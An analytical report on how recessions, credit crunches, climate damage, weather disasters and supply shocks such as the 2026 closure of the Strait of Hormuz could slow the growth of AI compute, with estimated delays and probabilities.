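Research spending rises in booms and falls in recessions, even though a company loses fewer sales in a recession when it moves engineers from current products to new ones. Barlevy (2007), in *On the Cyclicality of Research and Development*, attributes this to imitation. Rivals soon copy a new product, so its inventor earns most of the profit early and wants those early years to fall in a boom. Companies therefore postpone research during recessions even when they can afford it. AI companies face quick imitation too, but a company that postponed research until a boom might lose its customers to a rival.

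Access to credit also affects how companies' research spending changes in a downturn. Aghion and colleagues (2012) studied data on French companies from 1993 to 2004. In downturns, companies with easy access to credit devoted a larger share of their investment to research, while those short of credit devoted a smaller share.

The 2008 crisis cut research spending only slightly. American companies' spending on research and development fell 4 per cent, from $291 billion in 2008 to $279 billion in 2010. The damage was greater where credit became scarce. Huber (2018) studied German companies that borrowed from Commerzbank, which cut its lending after losing money on investments abroad. The companies' growth slowed for two years, and their patenting and productivity fell. *How bank shocks affect the innovation activity of UK firms*, from the Institute of Economic Affairs, describes British research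 which found that trouble at a company's bank reduced innovation at small and medium-sized firms but hardly affected large ones, which could raise money elsewhere.

Companies cut spending on equipment much more readily than spending on research staff. Google's revenue grew by about 9 per cent in 2009, yet it cut its capital spending by two thirds, from $2.4 billion to $0.8 billion. In 2010 capital spending returned almost to its earlier level, not counting the purchase of a large office building in New York. Compute counts as capital spending, so a forecaster who assumed that AI investment would fall by 4 per cent in a crisis, as research budgets did after 2008, would probably be far too optimistic.

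### What happens to equipment after a bust

In the late 1990s, telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable. Internet traffic roughly doubled every year, but capacity grew much faster and prices collapsed. By 2002 the companies were using only a few per cent of America's long-distance fibre, and their investment roughly halved between 2000 and 2003. Global Crossing, which owned a worldwide network, went bankrupt with more than $20 billion of assets on its books. A Singaporean company then bought 61.5 per cent of it for $250 million. The cables kept working throughout, and cheap fibre later helped companies such as Google expand.

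An AI bust would leave less of lasting value. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion. A third of that pays for buildings and power supply, which last for decades, and the rest pays for computing equipment, which better chips will make obsolete within several years.

Over a shorter period, though, the chips would almost certainly stay in use. Epoch AI cites an estimate that running one of Nvidia's H100 chips takes about $1,000 of electricity a year, while renting one out brings in more than $15,000. Even if rents fell by four fifths, they would still be three times the cost of electricity, so a bankrupt owner's creditors would have good reason to keep the chips running. A financial crisis can stop compute from growing, but unlike a war, it removes very little existing compute.

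### Where the money comes from in late 2026

Capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle rose from $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh expects it to pass $800 billion in 2026, more than the companies' operations will bring in. *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that Amazon's operations brought in $42.4 billion in the third quarter, while it spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment. Alphabet fell $9.1 billion short. Microsoft was the only one of the four largest cloud companies to cover its spending, with $18.6 billion left over, according to *AI投融资跟踪半月报* (姚 and 丁, 2026).

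Bonds fill much of the gap. The large cloud companies sold about $28 billion of them a year between 2020 and 2024, about $120 billion in 2025, and more than that in the first half of 2026, according to Chicago Booth (2026). *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Federal Reserve figures showing that companies, including smaller borrowers, had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October 2026. Among highly rated companies outside finance, advanced computing accounted for about 31 per cent of the debt issued in 2026, compared with less than 6 per cent in 2023. Most of the large cloud companies' bonds run for more than five years, according to BIS, the central banks' bank, so the companies do not have to repay them during a short crisis.

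In *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, Brill (2026) argues that the large companies can carry this debt. It has risen by $365 billion since the end of 2024, but their annual earnings before interest, tax and depreciation have risen by $323 billion. Brill expects their combined cash shortfall to reach about $200 billion in 2027 and to disappear by 2029, a forecast that depends on earnings growing by 30 per cent a year. Brill manages bond portfolios at Invesco, which may hold these companies' debt.

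Private credit, meaning loans from investment funds and insurers rather than banks, is harder to track. Typically, a separate company borrows to build a data centre, and a cloud company signs a long lease that the lenders rely on for repayment. According to Lichtenberg, the Federal Reserve counted more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet started at seven large technology companies. These companies had also promised more than $2 trillion in purchase contracts and guarantees of equipment's future value. Life insurers and high-yield bond funds hold much of the riskiest debt. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, private lenders and utilities.

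Chip designers and cloud companies also buy shares in smaller AI companies and guarantee their debts, and some of the money comes back when the smaller companies buy chips and computing from them. 樊 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告*, reports the Federal Reserve's view that these arrangements could leave the large companies far more exposed to a downturn than the debt on their balance sheets suggests.

Gulf investors contribute tens of billions of dollars a year. With total AI capital spending heading for $1 trillion a year, Epoch AI calls this "significant, but not critical". The 2026 war put some of that money in doubt. AI developers also rely on customers and share sales. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 sold about $81 billion of shares, according to the Associated Press. Even if all of that went to the company, it would cover two years of compute and infrastructure at the third-quarter rate, but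 less than one year if spending keeps growing fourfold annually. At that growth rate, a developer cannot get through a long crisis on its savings unless it stops expanding.

### What different crises would cut

The next table gives rough judgments of how quickly each source would respond.

| Source of money | General recession | Credit crunch | Fall in AI shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' cash flow | Falls within two or three quarters as customers cut advertising and software budgets | Little direct effect | Little direct effect |
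| Cloud companies' bonds | Cost rises within months | New sales may stop within weeks; existing bonds stay in place | Cost rises within days |
| Private credit for data centres | New loans shrink over several months | New loans stop within weeks; half-built projects are at risk | Lenders demand more protection within months |
| Gulf funds | Fall over about a year if oil prices drop | Little direct effect | Losses may make investors cautious |
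| Share sales by AI developers | Harder within weeks | Harder within weeks | May stop within days |
| AI revenue | Growth may slow over several quarters | Falls if start-ups that buy AI run out of money | Falls if start-ups that buy AI run out of money |

Recent events suggest that a moderate fall in share prices does not stop the largest companies from investing. Alphabet's shares dropped 13 per cent the day after its third-quarter results, and Meta's fell by the same amount over several days. Yet 姚 and 丁 report that Alphabet kept its 2026 spending plan and announced more than $300 billion for 2027, while Meta raised the bottom of its spending range. Only Microsoft lowered its plan, from $175 billion to $170 billion, because some chip contracts were running late.

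Brill's forecast also suggests that if nobody would lend to the large cloud companies in 2027 and nothing else changed, they would have to close a funding gap of about $200 billion. That is a quarter of what they are spending in 2026, and they could cover part of it by suspending dividends and share buybacks. Developers that borrow against leases do not have that option and would probably have to stop building.

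### A crisis from outside, or disappointment with AI

A banking crisis that starts in property or government debt would reduce the supply of money for AI without changing what AI can earn. Lenders would have good reason to return once the panic ended, and AI companies might be among the first to get loans again. If investors instead concluded that AI could not earn back its cost, investment would not recover until revenue caught up, even in a healthy economy. The telecoms companies had to wait for revenue in the same way.

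A forecaster has to be careful not to count an AI bust twice. If returns disappoint because models have stopped improving, a forecast based on model performance will already have moved to later dates. But AI companies could also build useful models and still lose money on them. In the telecoms bust, companies failed because they had built too much capacity and competed its price away, even though internet traffic kept growing. If AI companies failed in a similar way, the loss of investment would cause a delay that the forecast didn't already include.

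Bond prices help distinguish the two kinds of crisis. In November 2026 the average highly rated American company paid less than 0.8 percentage points above the government's borrowing rate. Oracle paid 2.91 points above it on a $10 billion bond, partly because of its weaker credit rating. Alphabet paid 1.02 points on its euro bonds, up from 0.84 in May. Credit was cheap for most companies but getting more expensive for AI builders, which points to doubts about AI returns rather than a general shortage of money.

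Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned that opaque financing can make a sell-off worse because investors do not know who holds the risk. An ordinary recession could therefore set off an AI bust that would otherwise have come later or not at all.

### An example: investment 40 per cent below plan for two years

Suppose that a recession and credit crunch keep AI investment 40 per cent below plan for two years. Let today's compute be 1, and let it normally grow by a factor of G each year, so that it would reach G² after two years. If existing chips stay in use and only purchases shrink, it reaches:

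1 + 0.6 · (G² − 1)

At the present world growth rate of 2.2-fold a year, compute reaches 3.3 times today's level instead of 4.8 times. Under the delay rule from the growth models, this shortfall means a delay of just under six months. The table repeats the calculation for other cuts and growth rates, including the growth of a leading developer's training compute, which is about fivefold a year.

| Investment below plan for two years | Fivefold growth | 2.2-fold growth | 1.25-fold growth |
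|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 months | 3 months | 4 months |
| 40% | 4 months | 6 months | 8 months |
| 60% | 6 months | 10 months | 13 months |

Cutting investment to 40 per cent below plan is much milder than cutting it to 40 per cent below last year's level, because the plan is for rapid growth. If investment fell 40 per cent below last year's level and stayed there for two years, the delay at 2.2-fold growth would be about 13 months, assuming each dollar buys 40 per cent more compute every year.

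Whether the delay then shrinks or grows depends on how investment recovers. If investment returns to its planned level after two years, the missing chips soon make up only a small part of the total, and the six-month delay shrinks to about two months a year later and one month the year after that. If investment only resumes its old growth rate, it stays 40 per cent below plan permanently and the delay grows to nearly eight months. If that growth rate were only 1.25-fold a year, the delay would eventually exceed two years.

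A 40 per cent cut would be severe but has precedents in the telecoms bust and at Google in 2009. Most recessions would cause a smaller one. The United States had twelve recessions between 1948 and 2020, about one every six years, and few reduced investment in computing or communications by that much.

### What would soften the blow

Chips would probably get cheaper. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's gross margin at 70 to 75 per cent, so a chip that sells for $40,000 may cost the company about $10,000 to make. If weak demand lowered the price of computing equipment by 30 per cent, a campus would become 20 per cent cheaper, because equipment makes up two thirds of its cost, and each dollar would buy 25 per cent more. A 40 per cent cut in spending would then reduce purchases by only 25 per cent, and the delay at 2.2-fold growth would fall from six months to between three and four.

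As long as chipmakers cannot meet demand, a modest cut in spending might shorten the queue for chips without reducing the number they make. But chipmakers that expect weak sales may postpone new factories, which would limit supply after demand recovers.

A recession would also free up electricity and workers. American power generation fell by 4 per cent in 2009, an average of 19 gigawatts. That is well over half of the roughly 30 gigawatts that AI data centres could draw at the start of 2026. The spare power would not always be where data centres could connect, however. American construction employment fell by almost 30 per cent between 2006 and early 2011. A similar slump would make electricians and builders much easier to hire.

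In a recession, demand for AI might hold up better than other demand if companies used it to cut costs. Hershbein and Kahn (2018) found that after 2007, employers in the worst-hit American cities raised the skill requirements in their job advertisements and invested more in computers. But a company short of cash may also cancel AI subscriptions that have not yet saved it money.

Government spending would probably arrive too late to prevent the first year's loss. Congress passed its main stimulus law fourteen months after the American recession began in December 2007. That law included about $20 billion for research, about as much as the five large cloud companies now spend on equipment and buildings in nine days. Central banks can act much faster. On 23 March 2020 the Federal Reserve promised to buy corporate bonds, and large companies were soon borrowing record sums, weeks before it bought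 any. The Federal Reserve would have a strong reason to do the same in a general credit crunch, but a weaker one if AI companies were the only ones investors refused to lend to.

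## Climate stress: measured effects and the exposure of chips and data centres

Climate change could slow AI in two ways. Gradual warming could make the world poorer, leaving less money for compute, and a drought, flood, freeze or heatwave could halt production at a plant that the chip industry depends on. Economists have studied the economic damage from gradual warming for decades, but their estimates still differ by a factor of ten.

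### How much warming lowers output

Much of the disagreement is about what happens after a hot year. If output dips and then fully recovers, the damage stays small. If the lost growth never returns, each further hot year adds to the loss, which becomes enormous by 2100. Nath, Ramey and Klenow (2025), in *How Much Will Global Warming Cool Global Growth?*, argue for something in between, because countries learn from one another. In their model, a country's productivity Q follows:

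Q(t) ∝ μ · Q(t−1)^(1−ω) · Q*(t−1)^ω

Here Q* is productivity in the technologically leading countries, μ is how well the country adopts and develops technology, and ω is how much it draws on the leaders. If heat permanently lowers μ by 0.1 per cent and ω is 0, the country falls another 0.1 per cent behind every year for ever. If ω is 0.1 instead, the gap stops widening at 0.1/0.1, or 1 per cent, because what the country learns from the leaders then offsets each new loss.

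Using data from 1960 to 2019, Nath and colleagues find that temperature affects growth for more than a decade but not permanently. They project that 3.7°C of warming would lower world output in 2099 by 8 to 13 per cent, or 2.2 to 3.5 per cent per degree. Sub-Saharan Africa would lose 21 per cent, while Europe would gain 0.6 per cent. The United States, where most leading AI companies are, would probably lose less than the world average. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (Kopits, Kraynak and colleagues, 2025) applies the same climate and growth assumptions to the results of several studies and projects American losses of 0.4 to 3.4 per cent by 2100.

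Bilal and Känzig (2024), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, estimate a far larger effect, with another 2°C of warming by 2100 lowering world output per person by 53 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 29 to 77 per cent). Most studies compare countries that had an unusually hot year with countries that didn't, which removes any effect that hits every country at once. Bilal and Känzig used global average temperature instead, because warm oceans bring droughts and storms to many countries together.

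This method's weakness is its small sample. The world has only one average temperature a year, so 1960 to 2019 supplies 60 observations, and the damage from an oil crisis in a warm year could be mistaken for an effect of heat. Bilal and Känzig controlled for recessions and commodity prices, and found similar effects in data going back to 1860. *The Global Versus Local Identification of Macroeconomic Damages*, by Owen and Schneider, takes the result seriously but objects that it combines very different local risks into a single relationship. Bilal and Känzig's estimate deserves some weight as a bad case, but not as the central estimate.

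Kotz, Levermann and Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published another high estimate in April 2024, putting the cost of climate change at $38 trillion a year by 2049. They retracted the paper on 3 December 2025, according to Retraction Watch (2025). Critics had found that faulty data for Uzbekistan made the projected loss for 2100 about three times as large as in earlier studies. The corrected analysis gives an income loss of 17 per cent after 26 years instead of 19 per cent, but one critic, Christof Schötz, says that it still understates the uncertainty. According to EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken*, a network of central banks had built the original results into its climate scenarios. Forecasters should therefore check which version a borrowed figure comes from.

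The next table converts the three estimates that still stand into effects over ten years. For the two world estimates, it assumes 0.26°C of warming per decade, the pace in Bilal and Känzig's scenario. For the US estimate, it spreads the loss evenly over the years to 2100. All three conversions assume that compute spending falls by the same percentage as output.

| Estimate | Output lost after ten years | Delay if compute grows 2.2-fold a year | Delay if compute grows 1.25-fold a year |
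|---|---|---|---|
| Kopits and colleagues (United States) | 0.05 to 0.5% | Up to 2 days | Up to a week |
| Nath and colleagues (world) | 0.6 to 0.9% | 3 to 4 days | 10 to 15 days |
| Bilal and Känzig (world) | 7% | 5 weeks | 4 months |

Even these delays are probably too long for a forecast that extrapolates recent trends. Bilal and Känzig estimate that warming had already cut the world's annual growth rate by a third by 2019. If they are right, AI companies raised billions despite that drag, and the investment trend already includes it, so the forecaster needs to add only the effect of any further increase.

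### Heat and invention

In the model used by Nath and colleagues, the leading countries have no other country to catch up with, so anything that slows research there slows every country permanently. Nath and colleagues add nearly one percentage point to their estimate of losses to account for this, but say they have no direct evidence that heat harms innovation.

In *Environmental Dynamics and Interactions with Innovation* (2025), Drouven and two colleagues followed about 180,000 prolific American inventors from 2000 to 2020. Each day above 20°C, rather than between 10 and 15°C, in the previous three years lowered an inventor's patent filings by about 0.12 per cent. The effect came mainly from California and was weaker where air conditioning was common. Since 20°C is pleasant and much hotter days did not reduce filings dramatically more, some inventors may have spent fine days outdoors instead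 of working.

If ten more such days every year, or thirty over three years, reduced the useful work of AI companies' researchers by 3.6 per cent, AI progress would slow by 0.6 per cent, a delay of about two days a year. This assumes that labour has a weight of one third and that algorithms supply half of progress. Heat also affects people who work in cooled buildings. *Hot weather hits productivity* (2023) found that productivity at a climate-controlled high-tech factory in China dropped by 0.83 per cent for each extra degree outdoors, partly because workers slept badly. A decade of warming would therefore reduce such a factory's output by about 0.2 per cent. But Long and Wang find that rising temperatures in China led companies to invent more climate technology, which does little for AI.

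### Taiwan's drought of 2021

Taiwan depends on typhoons to fill its reservoirs, and 2020 was the first year in 56 in which none made landfall. By the following spring some reservoirs were below 5 per cent of capacity, according to Interconnected Risks' *Taiwan drought*. Chipmakers need large amounts of very pure water to rinse wafers, the silicon discs on which they make chips. From 6 April the government cut supplies to companies in two Taichung science parks by 15 per cent and shut off other users in the area for two days a week, the South China Morning Post reported in *Taiwan chip makers’ water supplies cut as drought threatens island’s reserves*.

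TSMC trucked in water and said repeatedly between February and May that production had not suffered, according to Barrett (2021), in *Taiwan’s drought is exposing just how much water chipmakers like TSMC use*. The American memory-chip maker Micron expected higher costs at its Taiwanese plants, the Bangkok Post reported. FIIA's *Water insecurity in semiconductor supply chains* (2026) cites the drought as having interrupted chip supply, although the companies' statements don't support that. The companies had reasons to play down any disruption, but TSMC's revenue rose by about a quarter that year, which would have been difficult with idle fabs.

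Farmers bore most of the shortage. The government stopped irrigation on 183,000 acres (74,000 hectares), around a fifth of Taiwan's irrigated land, and also built a desalination plant and a pipeline to Hsinchu, where TSMC has its headquarters, according to The Japan Times (2021). A hectare of flooded rice needs roughly 10,000 tonnes of water per crop, so that land would normally take about 740 million tonnes. TSMC used around 130 million tonnes in all of 2024, according to Culpium's *Washed Wafers vs Washed Cutlery, TSMC Braces for Drought*. The government can therefore keep the fabs supplied through a bad year if it is willing to give up a rice crop.

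Trucks alone could not replace all of TSMC's water, since that would take nearly 18,000 deliveries a day at 20 tonnes a load. The danger is therefore a drought that lasts two or three years, after the government has already cut off water to farmers.

Taiwan had another very dry spell in early 2026, and the authorities again expected to cope. In June the water agency said supplies would be stable through September, with about a month of safe storage in the reservoirs, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's water supply stable through September* (2026). The next day, TSMC's chief executive said he was worried about water but the company was shorter of talent, according to AsiaOne's *TSMC boss frets about shortages of talent, water in Taiwan* (2026).

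### The Texas freeze and the flood at Spruce Pine

In February 2021 extreme cold overwhelmed the Texas power grid, and three chipmakers in Austin had to stop production. NXP (2021) shut two fabs on 15 February and could not let staff back into the clean rooms until the 27th. It had only just restarted on 11 March, and lost about a month of production and $100 million of revenue. Samsung needed more than a month to return to full capacity. The shutdown affected 71,000 wafers and cost Samsung $270 million to $360 million, according to Data Center Dynamics. Infineon (2021) did not expect to return to its earlier output until June, and could not make up the lost chips because its fab had no spare capacity.

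The blackouts lasted days, but restarting a fab takes longer because engineers have to clean the rooms, recalibrate the machines and check every half-finished wafer. The effect on world chip supply was still small. Clarke, in *Qualcomm, Tesla, Renesas hit by Samsung’s Texan winter*, cites an estimate that Samsung's fab made nearly 5 per cent of the world's chips on the largest standard wafers, so a full month's stop removed about 0.4 per cent of a year's supply of those chips. None of the four fabs made the most advanced chips. Scientists disagree about whether warming makes such freezes more likely.

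Hurricane Helene threatened a much narrower part of the chain. To make wafers, companies melt silicon in crucibles of exceptionally pure quartz, and two producers at Spruce Pine, North Carolina, supply over 80 per cent of that quartz. The figure comes from *WE’VE GOT A LOT OF PEOPLE KILLED HERE*, by Hunterbrook, a news outlet with ties to an investment fund. Both producers stopped work on 26 September 2024. Sibelco restarted on 10 October, according to Project Blue. The Quartz Corp took some weeks longer, but it had raw material in Norway and stocks of finished quartz, and expected no critical shortage (The Quartz Corp, 2024).

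Floods did far more damage to the computer industry in 2011, when they submerged factories in Thailand that made hard drives and their parts. Several manufacturers had built in the same low-lying industrial parks, which stayed under water for weeks. World shipments of drives fell by almost 30 per cent in the last quarter of 2011 and took most of 2012 to recover.

### How a local event can stop a global industry

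A disaster at Spruce Pine would barely show up in estimates of climate damage to the whole economy, because an input's weight in them depends on what it costs. An input with sales of $1 billion a year makes up about 0.001 per cent of world output, so the usual calculation would put the loss of half of it at 0.0005 per cent of world output. But if chipmakers have no substitute, half of chip production stops once their stocks run out. Nath and colleagues say that their estimates leave out kinds of supply-chain disruption that have not yet happened.

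For an input that nobody can replace, the loss is roughly:

lost output = share of supply lost × (length of stoppage − time that stocks last)

If the bracket is negative, the loss is zero. At Spruce Pine the share was over 80 per cent, but the stocks outlasted the stoppage. If the quarries had closed for six months when customers held three months' supply, the industry would have lost 80 per cent of its output for three months. At the present 2.2-fold growth in compute, that loss would delay AI by a little over two months. The size of the stocks and the time needed for repairs therefore matter more to a forecast than the plant's market share. TechInsights notes that chip companies have been building up safety stocks of materials such as quartz, but a fab cannot store months of electricity, or much water.

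### Water, heat and electricity

Data centres are less fragile than fabs. During the Texas freeze they kept running, largely on backup generators. In July 2022, when London reached 40°C, cooling failures took parts of Google's and Oracle's data centres there offline, but both companies restored most services within about a day. A training run can resume from its last saved copy, so such an outage delays it by little more than the time offline. Water is also a manageable problem, because operators can cool chips in closed loops that evaporate little water, though these use more electricity.

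Electricity is the tighter limit. *AI's power crunch hits Taiwan* (Li, 2026) lists grid capacity among the things AI data centres are now straining. PJM runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, including the huge cluster of data centres in Virginia. Its December 2025 auction to secure supply for 2027–28 fell 6.6 gigawatts short of its reliability target. Grids come closest to failing in heatwaves and freezes, when demand peaks and some power stations break down. A 2025 Texas law therefore lets the grid operator disconnect large new users in an emergency.

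These cuts need not reduce computing by much. Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that American grids could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users went without 0.25 per cent of their electricity each year, or the equivalent of 22 hours. Years-long waits for grid connections, which have little to do with weather, hold AI back far more.

Taiwan's fabs have fewer alternatives. TCAN, a Taiwanese campaign group, estimates that TSMC's electricity use on the island could reach 40 terawatt-hours by 2030, an average of 4.6 gigawatts. Fossil fuels supply about 84 per cent of the fabs' electricity, according to Taiwan Insight's *Water Nexus* (2025). Taiwan imports nearly all of its fossil fuels, so war threatens the fabs' power supply more than heat does.

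### How likely a long delay is

The annual chances in the next table are rough judgments. Since 2000, weather has stopped important plants for weeks at least three times, in 2011, 2021 and 2024, which suggests a rate of about 10 per cent a year. Only the 2011 Thai floods caused a shortage lasting months, which suggests a rate of about 4 per cent a year for such shortages. The table halves this rate because many of them would not affect the parts that AI needs. The last two events in the table have no precedent, so their rates are guesses. The cumulative chances cover the 8 years from 2027 to 2034 and the 33 years from 2027 to 2059.

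| Event | Delay to AI | Chance per year | Before 2035 | Before 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather stops one important fab or supplier for several weeks | A day or two | 10% | 57% | 97% |
| Flood, storm or drought cuts the supply of AI chips by a third for six months | 2 months | 2% | 15% | 49% |
| Drought in Taiwan halves the supply of AI chips for two years | 8 to 11 months | 0.2% | 2% | 6% |
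| Typhoon or flood wrecks several advanced fabs at once | More than a year | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |

Warming will probably raise these rates. If the chance of a six-month shortage averaged 3 per cent a year, the chance of at least one before 2060 would be 63 per cent. But companies are adapting. TSMC has built its newer fabs in southern Taiwan on foundations raised two metres, and its new fabs in Arizona and Japan mean one storm can no longer hit all its production.

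Weather alone is unlikely to cause delays of years, because chips already in use keep running and a drought does not destroy fabs. By 2060, gradual damage from warming could matter more than any single disaster. At the same pace of warming, Bilal and Känzig's estimate implies a world economy about 23 per cent smaller by then than it would otherwise be, which is equivalent to a delay of 14 months if compute is growing 1.25-fold a year. The estimates from Nath and colleagues imply a delay of one to two months.

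## Disruptions that have already happened: from Covid-19 to the closure of Hormuz

Between 2020 and 2026 a pandemic, a chip shortage and two wars interrupted supplies that the AI industry depends on. Forecasters can check whether AI progress slowed each time, instead of relying on forecasting models alone.

### The pandemic and the chip shortage

Covid-19 closed offices, laboratories and borders in early 2020, and world output fell by about 3 per cent that year. In *Unequal effects of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientists*, Myers and colleagues (2020) surveyed about 4,500 American and European scientists that April. Those in fields that depend on physical laboratories reported 30 to 40 per cent less time for research, while mathematicians, economists and computer scientists lost the least. AI researchers can run experiments from home as long as the data centre is working.

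Data centres kept working, and demand for them grew as people moved their jobs and shopping online. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, when much of the world was under lockdown. TSMC's revenue rose by 31 per cent in dollars that year. Nvidia's data-centre sales more than doubled in the year to January 2021, partly because it bought the networking company Mellanox.

The same boom in electronics helped cause the chip shortage. Carmakers expected a long slump in spring 2020 and cancelled their chip orders. Chipmakers sold the capacity to companies that made laptops and games consoles, so carmakers had to wait for chips when their sales recovered a few months later. A survey by the US Commerce Department found that the typical buyer's stock of chips fell from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five in 2021. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated that carmakers built 7.7 million fewer vehicles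 in 2021 because of the shortage. Nvidia also struggled to get enough supplies, but its data-centre sales grew by another 58 per cent in the year to January 2022.

Most of the chips that carmakers lacked are made on older production lines that don't make AI chips. The shortage was therefore a milder test of AI's chip supply than its cost to the economy suggests. It also shows that high bids can't be relied on to end a shortage quickly. A carmaker that can't finish a $30,000 car because it lacks a one-dollar chip would pay many times the normal price, but no bid could get a new production line built within months.

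### Ukrainian neon

Two companies in Mariupol and Odesa purified about half of the world's chip-grade neon, a gas used in the lasers that print circuit patterns on wafers. Both stopped production after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Neon prices rose several-fold, but no large chipmaker reported stopping production. After a smaller neon crisis in 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea, the industry had found other suppliers, built up stocks and adjusted its lasers to use less gas. It was also lucky that sales of phones and personal computers slumped in the second half of 2022, which reduced demand for chips.

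OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, six months after Russia invaded Ukraine. Outside estimates put its training compute at about 65 times that of GPT-3. This implies growth of about 4.5-fold a year between the publication of GPT-3 in May 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023, close to the fivefold annual trend for leading models since 2020. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but they show no sign that the pandemic, the chip shortage and the loss of neon together slowed the growth of AI.

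### How closing the Strait of Hormuz reaches AI

The 2026 war with Iran has been a harder test because it has lasted nine months and threatened several inputs at once. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. Iran then closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, and struck targets in the neighbouring Gulf states. Tankers had carried 20 million barrels of oil a day and about a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas (LNG) through the strait.

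Natural gas matters to AI because it generates electricity for chip fabs and data centres. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea get 30 to 40 per cent of their electricity from gas, and Taiwan and South Korea make nearly all the leading AI chips and much of the memory they use. Epoch AI reported that gas prices in Europe and Asia had risen by about 70 per cent by April. Higher gas prices make fabs and data centres more expensive to run, and a severe shortage could force governments to ration power.

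American data centres escaped this because the United States produces more gas than it uses and its export terminals were already full, so foreign buyers could not draw more gas abroad by offering higher prices. That protection may be weakening. Strategic Energy Map's *Energy infrastructure news* (2026), a log of the war's effects on energy supplies, reports that new American terminals have started up and exports have reached record levels.

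The closure also cut off helium. Chipmakers need it most when they etch circuits into a wafer, because it keeps the wafer at a precise temperature (Scientific American). Qatar supplied about 30 per cent of the world's helium, all of it a by-product of processing natural gas. Iranian drones forced Qatar to stop making LNG on 2 March, which stopped helium production too (Fortune, 2026). Helium is shipped as a very cold liquid, so a delayed cargo can warm up and escape as gas (Axios, *Iran war deflates critical helium production supplies*, 2026).

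Higher helium prices bring little extra supply, because producers decide how much gas to process based on the price of gas. Health Policy Watch puts the helium market at about $6 billion a year, compared with more than $170 billion for LNG. The war also reduced helium supply outside the war zone. Two Algerian plants began capturing less helium, Health Policy Watch reports, because European gas prices had soared and Algeria could send its gas straight to Europe by pipeline.

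Iran also hit Oracle and Amazon Web Services data centres in the Gulf, and Amazon's customers lost some services. These were not AI data centres, but the attacks made investors more wary of projects such as Stargate UAE, which OpenAI's partners planned to eventually expand to five gigawatts.

Finally, the war threatened a source of funding for AI. The sovereign wealth funds of the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Qatar hold more than $5 trillion, and Gulf investments in AI reportedly total as much as $300 billion. Much of that money comes from oil and gas sales. In April, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates could still export more than 5 million barrels of oil a day through pipelines that avoid the strait, but that was only about a quarter of what used to pass through it.

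### Epoch AI's forecast of April 2026

Six weeks into the war, Epoch AI predicted that it would not matter much for AI even if the strait stayed closed for many more months, unless the fighting escalated dramatically. The prediction relied mainly on how profitable AI chips are. TSMC used 25,000 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 8 per cent of Taiwan's total, and the average industrial price was NT$3.81 per kilowatt-hour:

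25 billion kWh × NT$3.81 = NT$95 billion, or about $3 billion

Epoch AI puts TSMC's electricity costs at under 3 per cent of its revenue. With revenue of about $90 billion that year, the share is slightly over 3 per cent, but the difference doesn't change the conclusion. If electricity became ten times as expensive, the extra cost would be about 30 per cent of revenue. TSMC's operating profit is more than half of its revenue, so it would still make a healthy profit without raising its prices.

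TSMC could also pass higher electricity costs on to its customers. Of the roughly $10,000 that Nvidia pays its suppliers for a $40,000 chip, about $330 covers TSMC's electricity. A tenfold rise in power prices would add about $3,000, or less than 8 per cent of the chip's price. Epoch AI concluded that power prices in Asia would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten the fabs. For comparison, it cited an Oxford research group's estimate that a year-long closure of Hormuz might almost quadruple European gas prices.

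Chipmakers can't keep their electricity by paying more if a government cuts it off, but Epoch AI expected Taiwan and South Korea to ration other businesses' power first. It also thought the American government might make sure Taiwan got enough gas. It was less confident about helium and admitted knowing little about that market, but expected AI chipmakers to outbid other buyers.

Epoch AI was more worried about data centres not yet built. Some smaller cloud companies have weak finances, and an energy crisis that raised total costs by 10 to 20 per cent could make them cancel projects in Europe or Asia, though developers might build in the United States instead. Epoch AI also doubted that the Gulf would ever have hosted more than about 10 per cent of the world's AI data centres. With compute growing 2.2-fold a year, the world would make up even a permanent loss of 10 per cent in about seven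 weeks.

Epoch AI considered lost Gulf investment the most important direct effect. If Gulf money makes up 5 per cent of AI investment and nobody replaces it for two years, the method used earlier for recessions gives a delay of about three weeks.

Others were more alarmed. In April, *The AI economy runs on helium* (Lichtenberg, 2026) called the helium shortage a "$650 billion problem". Cameron Johnson, a supply-chain consultant in Shanghai, said in a report carried by KEYT that many suppliers had no helium to sell, even to a customer offering a million dollars. This was a serious objection to Epoch AI's reasoning, because chipmakers can outbid other buyers only if somebody has helium to sell.

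### What happened to the helium

The Strait of Hormuz stayed mostly closed even after Iran and the United States agreed a ceasefire in April and an interim deal in June. On 18 June, the busiest day in two months, there were only 25 commercial crossings, compared with about 120 a day before the war (MarineLink, *Oil Shipments Through Hormuz Pick Up on Back End of Ceasefire*, 2026). The truce collapsed in early July, and in September traffic fell to four vessels a day (Stephen N R, *Oil crisis deepens*, 2026).

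In November, Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) reported that the war had cut off about 30 per cent of the world's helium supply. That is Qatar's entire pre-war share, so the net shortfall may be smaller if other countries have increased production. Some of the loss will outlast the war. Strategic Energy Map reports that Qatar lost about 17 per cent of its LNG capacity for three to five years, and Health Policy Watch reports that Qatar's state energy company announced a permanent 14 per cent cut in helium exports.

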